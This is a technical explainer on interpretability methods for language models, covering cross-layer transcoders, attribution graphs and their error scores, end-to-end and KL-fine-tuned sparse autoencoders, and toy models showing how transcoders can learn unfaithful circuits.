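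L = ‖y₁ − ŷ₁‖² + … + ‖yₙ − ŷₙ‖² + λ Σ tanh(k · s · a)

The last sum is over all latents in all layers, where a is the latent's activation, s is the combined length of its output directions, and k is a constant. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off just below 1, the penalty grows with activation at first but is little larger for a strongly active latent than for a moderately active one. It therefore pushes activations down less than an L1 penalty does. Because the penalty includes s, the directions don't need a fixed length, unlike in a standard SAE.

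Suppose a two-layer model has true MLP outputs of (2, 0) at layer 1 and (3, 1) at layer 2. A latent that reads at layer 1 with activation 2 can have decoder vectors (1, 0) for layer 1 and (1.5, 0) for layer 2, which gives outputs of (2, 0) and (3, 0). The total squared error is 1, all at layer 2. A layer-2 latent with activation 1 and decoder vector (0, 1) removes this error. Per-layer transcoders would need another latent at layer 2 to produce the 3 in that layer's output.

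For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Shorter paths are easier to read, but the CLT may omit some steps the model actually takes.

A CLT also has many more weights, because each latent needs a separate direction for every later layer. With n layers, its decoders are about n/2 times as large as those of per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. Training one with 5 million latents on the 9-billion-parameter version, with three times as much text, would take about 3,800 hours. They still found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because CLTs need fewer latents.

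### Running the model on its replacement parts

A *replacement model* is the target model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction. It keeps the target model's token embeddings, attention layers, normalisation steps and the final matrix that produces the logits. In the full version, attention runs as usual on the resulting residual stream.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, and its replacement model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test included only prompts on which the original was right but gave its answer less than 80% probability. This excluded easy tokens, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, researchers can't study the replacement model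 in place of the original when the two disagree on half of these prompts.

This number depends heavily on the choice of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a transcoder replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. That test used 50 prompts for each stage of a narrow set of memory tasks, so the gap between 50% and 98.7% doesn't mean the smaller model has a better decomposition.

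### Exact by construction

To study one prompt, researchers use a *local replacement model*, which matches the original exactly. They first run the original on the prompt and record the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one), the divisors used in the normalisation steps, and the true MLP outputs. They then hold the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values and, at every layer and position, add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction. If the true output is (3, 1) and the CLT gives (2.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2).

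Every activation and logit now equals the original's, but this isn't evidence that the CLT is any good. A CLT with random weights would also match exactly, with larger error terms. If all the latents were off, the error terms would make up the whole MLP output.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear steps left in the replacement model are the latents' thresholds, so the input to each latent is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings and error terms. Researchers draw these as an *attribution graph*, with the latents, embeddings, errors and output logits as nodes and the contributions as edges. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains them.

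The equality also holds only for the recorded run. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but becomes less accurate away from it. If a researcher changes an activation, the error terms stay fixed while the real layers' outputs would change, so the two models can behave differently.

### How much of the graph runs through errors

Since the total always matches, Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of it the error terms supply. Both scores use the absolute values of the edge weights, rescaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the token embeddings entirely through latents.

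In a chain where each node gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error term, completeness is 0.80 regardless of the chain's length. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for a chain with two links and 0.41 for one with four. Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score even if every step is equally well explained.

The published example looks much like this. On one prompt, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

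| Decomposition with 10 million latents | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

With the CLT, 39% of the influence on the output started in error terms, compared with 63% with the per-layer transcoders, though both explained the typical node about equally well. Across the 260 test prompts, moving from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change tested. Adding latents also helped, with diminishing returns. Part of the CLT's advantage probably comes from its shorter paths rather than from a more accurate account of each layer.

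The averages hide some complete failures. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. Researchers also prune the weaker nodes to make the graphs legible, which makes them less complete. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for a version with 236 nodes.

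### Open models in 2026

Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs on closed models, but CLTs for several open models are now public. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) uses some of these to test an earlier claim about how language models plan rhymes. The software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with 70 to 80% of variance explained, a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. One training run on the Llama model, with 65,536 latents per layer, took 17 hours on eight H100s. The scores are higher than in the "telephone" example, but they come from other models and prompts. For example, one published GPT-2 graph, with a replacement score of 0.77, is for the easy sentence 'The opposite of "large" is'.

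Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on a larger open model, Alibaba's 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed number of active latents among the layers. Their baseline keeps the 10 most active latents in each layer. Their own method pools the latents from all layers and keeps the 360 that would write the most. They also trained a JumpReLU CLT, the type that Ameisen and colleagues use.

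| Target model | Which latents are active | Total latents | Active per token | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | JumpReLU | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | JumpReLU | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | JumpReLU | 1.2 million | 452 | 32.2% | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Top 10 in each layer | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.6% | Zhuo and colleagues |
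| Qwen3-8B-Base | Top 360 over all layers | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% | Zhuo and colleagues |

The errors for Qwen are unexplained variance, averaged over layers. Those for the Anthropic models are normalised squared errors, which may use a different denominator, so small differences between the two groups mean little. It's also hard to attribute the 32.2% to JumpReLU itself, since 41% of the latents in that run had stopped activating.

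Unexplained variance differed more between layers than between methods. With 10 latents per layer, it was between 5 and 12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer. When the number of latents could vary between layers, the CLT used 14 in layer 16 and fewer than one, on average, in layer 36. This reduced the unexplained variance in 27 layers but increased it in the last nine, by up to 2.2 percentage points.

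Zhuo and colleagues report that replacement and completeness scores also rose. But the loss, after rescaling, weights errors in every layer equally, and so does the average, regardless of how much an error in a particular layer changes the model's predictions. Zhuo and colleagues also excluded from training and evaluation any token whose activation was more than 20 times the average length, which was almost always the first token of a sequence. The figures therefore don't cover the massive activations that distort SAE scores.

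### Errors that build on each other

An error in reconstructing one MLP layer's output matters more when the later layers are replaced too. During training, the CLT reads activations only from the intact target model. In the full replacement model, it reads a residual stream that already contains the errors of all earlier layers. It may then activate the wrong latents, and attention may move the wrong information between positions.

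The same per-layer squared error can produce very different total errors, depending on how the layers' errors combine. Suppose that each of 17 layers adds an error of length 1. If the errors are all perpendicular and later layers don't change them, their total length is √17, or about 4. If they all point the same way, it is 17. If they all point the same way and each layer also enlarges the error it receives by 20%, it is about 106.

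*DifFRACT* (2026) uses transcoders to replace all 32 of the MLP layers it studies in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. The resulting pictures have the same overall composition, object placement and style as the originals, but textures, small objects and sharp edges change.

Low activation error doesn't guarantee that replacement layers work well with original ones. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds sparse transcoders to a base language model so that it behaves like a version fine-tuned for reasoning. It tests the adapted layers by swapping them into the fine-tuned model, either one at a time or as a consecutive run from the start or the end, and measuring the KL divergence of the mixed model's predictions. Removing the bridging loss, one term of the training loss, left the internal activations close to the fine-tuned model's but substantially raised the KL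 divergence in these mixed models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found an even clearer disagreement between the two measures in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They built a replacement model from the MLP layers' own neurons by keeping only the most active ones and setting the rest to zero. This worked badly on its own, with errors larger than the variance of the true outputs. Multiplying each layer's pruned output by a learned matrix brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoder replacement model, but the unexplained variance was still much higher than the transcoder model's.

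Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. They may be right, but the comparison favours the neurons, because the learned matrix's loss included KL divergence, while a standard transcoder trains on squared error alone. Even so, ranking decompositions by activation error can produce the opposite result from ranking them by the whole replacement model's predictions.

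### Why attention stays outside

All these replacement models keep the target's attention layers. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, so a transcoder predicts one output vector from one input vector. An attention layer's output at each position also depends on every earlier position.

Attention computes a pattern that determines which positions to draw on, then moves information from those positions. Moving the information is linear once the pattern is fixed, so the local replacement model can trace this step exactly. Computing the pattern involves products of activations at two positions, followed by a softmax. Because the local replacement model freezes the pattern, it doesn't explain how the pattern was computed.

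The attribution graph doesn't show how attention patterns are formed, which for some prompts is the part one wants to know about. Ameisen and colleagues use the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The model probably attends to the token that previously followed "Aunt", but the graph shows only that "Sally" earlier in the text led to "Sally" in the output. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph shows the letter B coming from the correct option, but not how the model determined that the option was correct. The replacement score doesn't penalise this gap, because it counts only influence that flows along the frozen attention patterns.

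One possible remedy is to explain each attention score by pairs of latents, one at the query position and one at the key position. But with 100 latents active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every two positions in every attention head. A single behaviour may also be spread over several heads, so that no one head's pairs explain it. Bushnaq and colleagues, who split the weights of attention layers instead of their activations, found that the resulting parts usually span several heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparse, so the target is no longer frozen.

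## Matching the model's final predictions

An end-to-end SAE has the same encoder, dictionary and sparsity penalty as a standard one, but the loss compares the model's predictions instead of its activations. Braun and colleagues proposed it because training an SAE on squared error does not favor latents that affect the model's output.

### Gradients through frozen layers

Each training step runs the frozen model twice on the same text. The first run is unmodified and gives the original next-token probabilities, y. In the second, the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations at one layer, and the later layers use them to compute new probabilities, ŷ. The gradient of the KL divergence between y and ŷ then passes back through the later layers to the SAE, and only the SAE's weights change.

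Suppose there are two possible tokens, with original probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and the reconstruction changes these to (0.5, 0.5). The slope of the KL divergence with respect to each logit is the new probability minus the original one, here (−0.4, 0.4), so training raises the first logit and lowers the second. Backpropagation then computes the slope for each coordinate of the reconstruction from how much that coordinate affects the logits. A coordinate that doesn't affect the logits gets a slope of zero, however wrong it is. In the earlier example, where the later layers used only the second number of (10, 1), the reconstruction (8, 1) would have a KL divergence of zero.

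### Three losses

Braun and colleagues compare three versions. The *local* loss is the standard one, squared error plus an L1 penalty. The *end-to-end* loss keeps the penalty, with a weight φ (λ divided by the number of dimensions), but replaces the squared error with the KL divergence:

L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The *end-to-end-plus-downstream* loss also compares the activations at later layers:

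L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ) + (β/n)(‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖² + …)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at successive later layers in the ordinary run, and ĥ₁, ĥ₂ and so on are the corresponding activations in the run with the SAE. n is the number of layers still to run, and β sets the weight of the whole term.

Braun and colleagues added the downstream term because a reconstruction could produce the right prediction through unusual computations, such as a transformation the model normally uses for something else. They left the SAE's own layer out of the term so that the SAE can still drop information that has little effect later. However, the term also pushes the SAE to reproduce details of later activations that don't affect the prediction. They did little tuning of this loss, and chose a β of 2.5 for layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 for layer 10.

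### Why KL divergence, and in which direction

One could also train the SAE on cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, but this would reward the SAE for improving on the model's predictions. Suppose the target model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" at 0.7 and "Canberra" at 0.3, and the next word in the text is "Canberra". A reconstruction that swaps the two probabilities lowers the cross-entropy from 1.20 to 0.36. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.34, so training on KL divergence would push it back towards the wrong answer. This is the right behaviour because the SAE is meant to explain this particular model, including its mistakes.

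Because KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, it also counts differences that may be noise and need no explanation, such as changes in the ranking of a thousand implausible words. As defined so far, it limits this problem by weighting each token by its original probability. If a token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, its term in the sum is only about 0.0007.

That weighting depends on which distribution comes first. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5),

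KL(p‖q) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

KL(q‖p) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

If p is the original and q the reconstruction, the reconstruction has made the model too unsure. The divergence is 0.37 with the original first and 0.51 with the reconstruction first. If q is the original and p the reconstruction, the model has become too confident, and the two values swap. Putting the original first therefore penalises a reconstruction more for losing a token to which the model gave a high probability, while the other order penalises it more for adding probability to a token that the model rated unlikely. The order matters most when the errors are large. Between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.88, 0.12), the two orders give 0.0020 and 0.0021.

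The papers differ in the order in which they write the two distributions in the KL divergence. Braun and colleagues put the reconstruction first, as does Karvonen (2025). Karvonen's paper, *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, proposes a version of the method that needs less compute. *Gemma Scope 2*, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), puts the original first. The formulas don't show which direction the training code computes. The KL function in PyTorch, the standard software library for this work, takes the approximating distribution as its first argument and weights the sum by the second. Someone who writes KL(ŷ, y) may be copying that argument order.

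### Results on GPT2-small

Braun and colleagues trained all three types on the residual stream of GPT2-small, using about 410 million tokens and a range of sparsity weights. They then picked three SAEs from layer 6 that raised cross-entropy by similar amounts:

| Training loss | L0 | Latents in use | CE increase | Average length relative to the original | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
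| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 | 11 h 20 min |
| End-to-end plus downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 | 11 h 24 min |

The lengths leave out the first token of each text. At equal L0, between 50 and 300, both new types of SAE raised cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as the local SAE did. The advantage was similar at layer 2, where SAEs with an L0 of about 18 raised cross-entropy by 0.101 (local), 0.043 (end-to-end) and 0.039 (with the downstream term). It was smaller at layer 10, where a local SAE with an L0 of 75 raised cross-entropy by 0.202, compared with 0.131 and 0.144 for slightly sparser end-to-end SAEs.

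End-to-end training took roughly 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. The difference was largest at layer 2, where local training runs only the first few layers of the model, while end-to-end training runs them all. The downstream term added only minutes, because the second run computes the later activations anyway. The local SAEs didn't catch up when given more compute, since neither a larger dictionary nor twice as much text noticeably improved their trade-off between L0 and cross-entropy.

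Layer 10 has a clear example of what the end-to-end SAEs leave out. The direction in which activations vary most at that layer mainly separates the first token of a text, which has an enormous value along it, from all the others. The local SAE reproduced this direction accurately, and one cluster of its dictionary contained 593 latents that pointed away from that direction. The SAE with the downstream term had two latents in that cluster. It reproduced the direction almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262).

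To check whether this mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced that component at every later position with its value from a different text. The KL divergence from the original predictions was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions they tested. So the local SAE had used hundreds of latents to represent a component that the model hardly uses after the first token, although errors in that component add heavily to the squared error.

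The local dictionary at layer 6 may also separate the uses of some words more finely than the model needs. One group of its latents distinguished "by" in "led by", "killed by" and "stop by", while the corresponding latents from the SAE with the downstream term responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. This is a judgement from reading examples, but it is consistent with a cruder measure, in which latents in the local dictionary were on average closer in direction to their nearest neighbours than latents in either of the other dictionaries were to theirs.

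### Errors at later layers and across random seeds

The end-to-end SAE matched the model's predictions without matching the activations that normally produce them. Its squared error on those activations was much higher than the local SAE's at every later layer. Adding the downstream term removed almost all of this difference in the last few layers, while L0 and the CE increase stayed close to those of pure end-to-end training.

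Part of the error comes from shrinkage, which is far worse here than in a local SAE. The later layers normalise their inputs, so shortening a reconstruction barely changes the predictions. There is also no squared error at the SAE's own layer to counteract the L1 penalty. At layer 6, the end-to-end reconstructions were on average less than a third as long as the originals, which roughly triples the relative weight of everything the later layers add.

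Shrinkage is only part of the explanation. Normalising the activations before comparing them greatly improved the variance explained by both end-to-end types, but the SAEs kept roughly the same ranking. The directions of the end-to-end SAEs' reconstructions were also noticeably less accurate at the SAE's own layer. Some of this is because they use at most about half as many latents.

Braun and colleagues also retrained each type of SAE with a different random seed, which changed both the initial weights and the sample of text. Two local SAEs learned similar directions, as did two with the downstream term, but two pure end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. All of these SAEs used an L1 penalty, which was enough to make the local GPT2-small SAEs in Delisle and Tan's experiments reproducible, but not the SAEs trained only to match the final predictions. Many different dictionaries can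 produce nearly the same output distribution, so a researcher who trains one can't tell whether its latents are the ones the model uses.

### Automated interpretability scores

Better predictions would be of little use if nobody could understand the latents, so Braun and colleagues also tested how well the latents could be explained. For about 200 latents per SAE, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation of each latent from five texts that activated it strongly. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on 20 strongly activating examples, with a perfect prediction scoring 1.

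At similar L0, the SAEs with the downstream term scored the same as local ones, within the margin of error, at all three layers. At similar CE increase, they scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. The second comparison favours them because they reach a given CE increase with fewer active latents. At layer 6, it compares a downstream SAE with 36.8 active latents to a local one with 69.4, so the higher score may come from sparsity alone. The fairer reading is that adding the downstream term doesn't reduce interpretability on this test. The test is narrow because it uses only strong activations, and the comparison doesn't cover pure end-to-end SAEs, which are the ones with unstable dictionaries.

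### The Goodhart objection

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers had been judging SAEs by their CE increase at a given L0. End-to-end training optimizes close substitutes for both quantities, so it should improve an SAE's results on this measure whether or not its latents are better.

Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that mechanistic interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for this directly. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* had already suggested the excess KL divergence of SAE errors over random ones as a target for better methods.

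This is a good reason to train on KL divergence, but CE increase is still weaker evidence for SAEs trained that way. A local SAE isn't trained to keep CE increase small, so a small increase suggests that it picked up information the model uses. For an end-to-end SAE, the same result mostly shows that the optimisation worked. Evidence about its latents has to come from tests outside the loss, and the results so far are mixed. The SAEs with the downstream term did well on the seed test and interpretability scores, while the pure end-to-end SAEs failed the seed test.

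### Fine-tuning at the end of training

Karvonen examines the compute that end-to-end training needs and its results on a wider set of tests. It can need much more compute than the 2 to 3.5 times that Braun and colleagues measured. Collecting activations for a local SAE takes one forward pass, which can stop at the SAE's layer, and the saved activations can be used to train any number of SAEs. End-to-end training takes two full forward passes and a backward pass for each SAE. For six SAEs at a middle layer, Karvonen estimates that the compute used to run the language model could grow by a factor of up to 48: 4 from the additional passes, 2 from running every layer, and 6 because the SAEs can't share activations. End-to-end training also rules out shuffling activations from different texts, which usually improves SAEs, because the later layers need each text in order.

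Karvonen's solution is to train on squared error as usual and change the loss only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5 and 10% of a typical run:

L = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL(ŷ, y))

where α is the squared error divided by the KL divergence, recalculated for every batch. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.5, then α is 400, both terms equal 200, and the total is 200, as it was before the switch. A sparsity penalty tuned for the first phase therefore keeps about the right strength in the second. A fixed α would need retuning for each model and layer, since the ratio between the two losses ranged from 50 to 1,000. Training has to treat α as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise α times the KL divergence would always equal the squared error, and the predictions would have no influence on the SAE.

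In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, the fine-tune reduced the CE increase by 20 to 50%. Karvonen also trained TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens, and compared the fine-tune with training on both KL divergence and squared error from the start. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, the fine-tune did as well or better in about half the time. With 20, it did worse and hadn't finished converging. With 160, even squared error alone did about as well as full end-to-end training.

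The full end-to-end loss in this comparison differs slightly from both of Braun and colleagues' versions. It includes squared error at the SAE's own layer, which they deliberately left out, and has no terms for later layers. Karvonen kept the squared error because fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave virtually the same cross-entropy but a much worse reconstruction.

### What does the fine-tune correct?

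Braun and colleagues concluded that local SAEs must be learning latents that aren't the most important ones for the model's performance. Karvonen's experiments suggest that, for TopK SAEs at least, much of the gap has a simpler cause. Restricting the fine-tune to a rank-2 change in the SAE's weight matrices, which has a tiny fraction of the free parameters of a full update, still gave more than half the improvement. Leaving the SAE unchanged and adding a small trainable correction after it gave about 60% of the improvement. Adding such a correction to an already fine-tuned SAE gave almost no further improvement.

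Adjustments this small shouldn't recover so much if training on squared error had produced the wrong dictionary. Karvonen infers that the different fixes remove the same error, and that this error is common in SAEs trained on squared error and easy to correct. The experiments don't identify the error. In three of the four SAEs Karvonen examined, fine-tuning also changed the decoder more than the encoder, so it altered what the latents add to the reconstruction more than what they respond to.

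The disagreement may partly come from the SAEs. Braun and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT2-small. Such SAEs have shrinkage and generally reconstruct less accurately than TopK SAEs, so their comparison left more room for improvement. The layer 10 example shows that some of the improvement involved which latents the SAE learned.

Changing the language model instead can give a similar improvement. This method keeps a trained SAE fixed and adds *LoRA adapters*, small low-rank changes to the model's weights, so that the model works better with the SAE's reconstructions. Karvonen found that adapters on every layer did slightly worse than fine-tuning the SAE, and adapters only after the SAE did much worse. Adapters before the SAE can also change the activations to suit it. With either placement, the target model is no longer frozen.

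### Results beyond cross-entropy

SAEBench, a set of benchmarks that Karvonen helped to build, measures SAEs on practical interpretability tasks that are not part of the loss. *Sparse probing* tests whether single latents detect labelled concepts. *RAVEL* tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering related facts, such as the language spoken there. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) checks whether removing the latents for a concept damages a classifier for that concept. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) checks whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue. The results on Gemma-2-2B were mixed:

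| Change in training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune added to ReLU SAEs | Sparse probing, RAVEL | SCR, TPP |
| Fine-tune added to TopK SAEs | SCR, TPP (small changes) | RAVEL, unlearning (small changes) |
| End-to-end training of TopK SAEs throughout | None reported | RAVEL, feature absorption, TPP, SCR |

Unlearning tests whether removing latents can remove knowledge from the model. Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead.

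The last row is the best available test of the Goodhart objection, and the result counts against end-to-end training. These SAEs had similar cross-entropy to the fine-tuned ones but did clearly worse on several tasks. Karvonen suspects this is because the data wasn't shuffled, so each batch was filled with related tokens from the same few texts. But in a separate test of the fine-tune, increasing the number of texts per batch from 2 to 32 made no significant difference. This is evidence against the explanation, although nobody has repeated the test for a full end-to-end run.

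Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end SAEs might represent the model's computation more faithfully and score lower because that computation is hard to interpret. SAEBench can't rule this out, since it rewards latents that correspond neatly to human concepts. But nothing in the experiment favors this over the simpler explanation that the latents are worse.

The short fine-tune seems to offer a better trade-off, because it sacrifices less and improves cross-entropy with little extra compute. Karvonen expects circuit analysis to benefit most, because smaller errors would leave less of the model's behaviour in unexplained error nodes, but didn't test this.

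### Use in public releases

The method has reached at least one large collection. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs on squared error and then fine-tuned "a select few" with

L = (MSE + αβ · KL(y, ŷ)) / (1 + β)

where α is the same ratio as before and β sets how much the predictions count. Karvonen's loss is the case β = 1. At β = 3, the KL term makes up three quarters of the total, and at β = 0 only the squared error remains. The same formula works for transcoders, with the MSE measured on the layer's output.

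Most of the collection still relies on reconstruction error alone.

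## When the right output comes from a different computation

A decomposition can reproduce every output of the target model without explaining any of them. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example for parameter decomposition, where each part is a set of weights and a separate rule determines which parts are necessary for each input. For every training input x, they invent a part θₓ that gives the same output for x as the target model does. The rule then marks θₓ as necessary for x and unnecessary for every other input.

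The parts should also sum to the target model's weights. These invented parts don't, but we can add one more, equal to the target's weights minus the sum of the others, and declare it unnecessary for every input. The decomposition now matches the target on all the training data, uses one part per input and sums to the right weights. However, it is just a lookup table, with no entry for a new input. Apart from the final subtraction, building it takes only the target's outputs, so we learn nothing from it about how the model computes them.

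Bushnaq and colleagues rule out this solution by requiring the output to stay the same whichever combination of unneeded parts is removed. The solution fails that test because leaving another input's part switched on can change the output for x. Standard transcoders and CLTs have no such requirement. Testing on new inputs would quickly reveal a complete lookup table, but a few memorised entries among otherwise sensible latents are harder to notice.

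### A transcoder that memorises an input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case of this kind small enough to check by hand. The note is preliminary, and Olah asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence. Olah argues that unfaithfulness is a greater concern for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE describes what a vector contains, so an odd choice of latents may make the computation hard to follow but won't misdescribe it. A transcoder describes how a layer computes its output, and this description can be wrong even if every latent is monosemantic and the squared error is low.

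The target in Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a vector, using two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each number in a training input is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. With a tanh sparsity penalty, similar to the one used for CLTs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these two latents for each number.

Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs copies of one vector, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The target layer treats p like any other vector, but the transcoder learned an extra latent that contributes

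p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

to the output. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. When the input is p, the dot product is 3, the latent's activation is 1, and it writes p, which is the right answer. The ordinary latents for the first three numbers had meanwhile rotated so that they stayed off when the input was p.

Memorising p lowers the sparsity penalty, because the ordinary solution needs three active latents on p and the memorised one needs only one. It doesn't make the output more accurate. The reduction matters more when p is common or the penalty is strong, and Olah found that the product of p's frequency and the penalty's strength determined whether such latents formed. The latent is unfaithful here because the target has no special mechanism for p. Real language models probably do memorise some of their training data, and a latent like this would be faithful to a model that had memorised p.

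### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The two mechanisms give different results as soon as the input moves away from p. If the input's first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the true output starts (0.9, 1, 1). The memorised latent's activation also falls to 0.9, so it writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), changing three outputs instead of one.

The *Jacobian* of a layer is the table of slopes that records how much each output changes with each input. For the first three numbers at p, the rows are:

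| | Target layer | Transcoder with the memorised latent |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of output 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Slopes of output 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Slopes of output 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Olah's proposed remedy, *Jacobian matching*, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the loss. In this example, six entries are off by 1, so the extra term is 6. Computing whole Jacobians would be extremely expensive for a real layer, so training multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results:

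‖J(target)v − J(transcoder)v‖²

If each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1, there are eight possible vectors. Two give a squared difference of 12 and six give 4, so the average is 6, the same as for the full tables.

In the toy model, this removed the memorised latent, although the latents for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated. Like the downstream term in end-to-end training, it constrains how the decomposition reaches its output, but within a single layer.

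Olah raises two problems with using Jacobian matching on real models. A transcoder could adjust its slopes without changing its mechanism much, by adding latents with large weights and very negative offsets. These latents are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. The target's Jacobian may also contain slopes that a transcoder should not reproduce. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other features, activating it produces one large effect in the Jacobian and nine small ones that are side effects of superposition, and a perfect match would copy all ten.

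### How a CLT can skip steps

Olah points out that a per-layer transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the target model's, because the transcoder has to produce each layer's real output after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) loosens this constraint because its latents at layer 1 can write directly to layer 10, whatever the layers in between compute.

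*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a two-layer model with hand-set weights. The inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and the model computes whether both a ≠ b and c ≠ d. The first layer has four neurons, ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1) and the same two for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which adds the four results and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both conditions hold.

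The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any latents at the second layer. Four of its latents each detected one of the four combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model recovered both steps. The model no longer produces the right answer when its second-layer neuron is removed, so the CLT leaves out a step that the model needs.

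The CLT penalty favours this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of a latent's output directions. One latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a combined length of √9 = 3, whereas nine latents that each write a vector of length 1 to a single layer have a total of 9. Once an early latent is active, using it to write the result of a later step therefore adds less to the penalty than activating another latent to compute that step, and it adds nothing to L0.

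Real models show some signs of this. In CLTs for GPT2-small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained with the same summed loss had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers traced the top prediction for several dozen prompts. Nearly all the contributions in the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers, while those in the per-layer transcoders' graphs were spread fairly evenly across layers. The Gemma comparison is weaker evidence because the two sets of transcoders came from different public releases.

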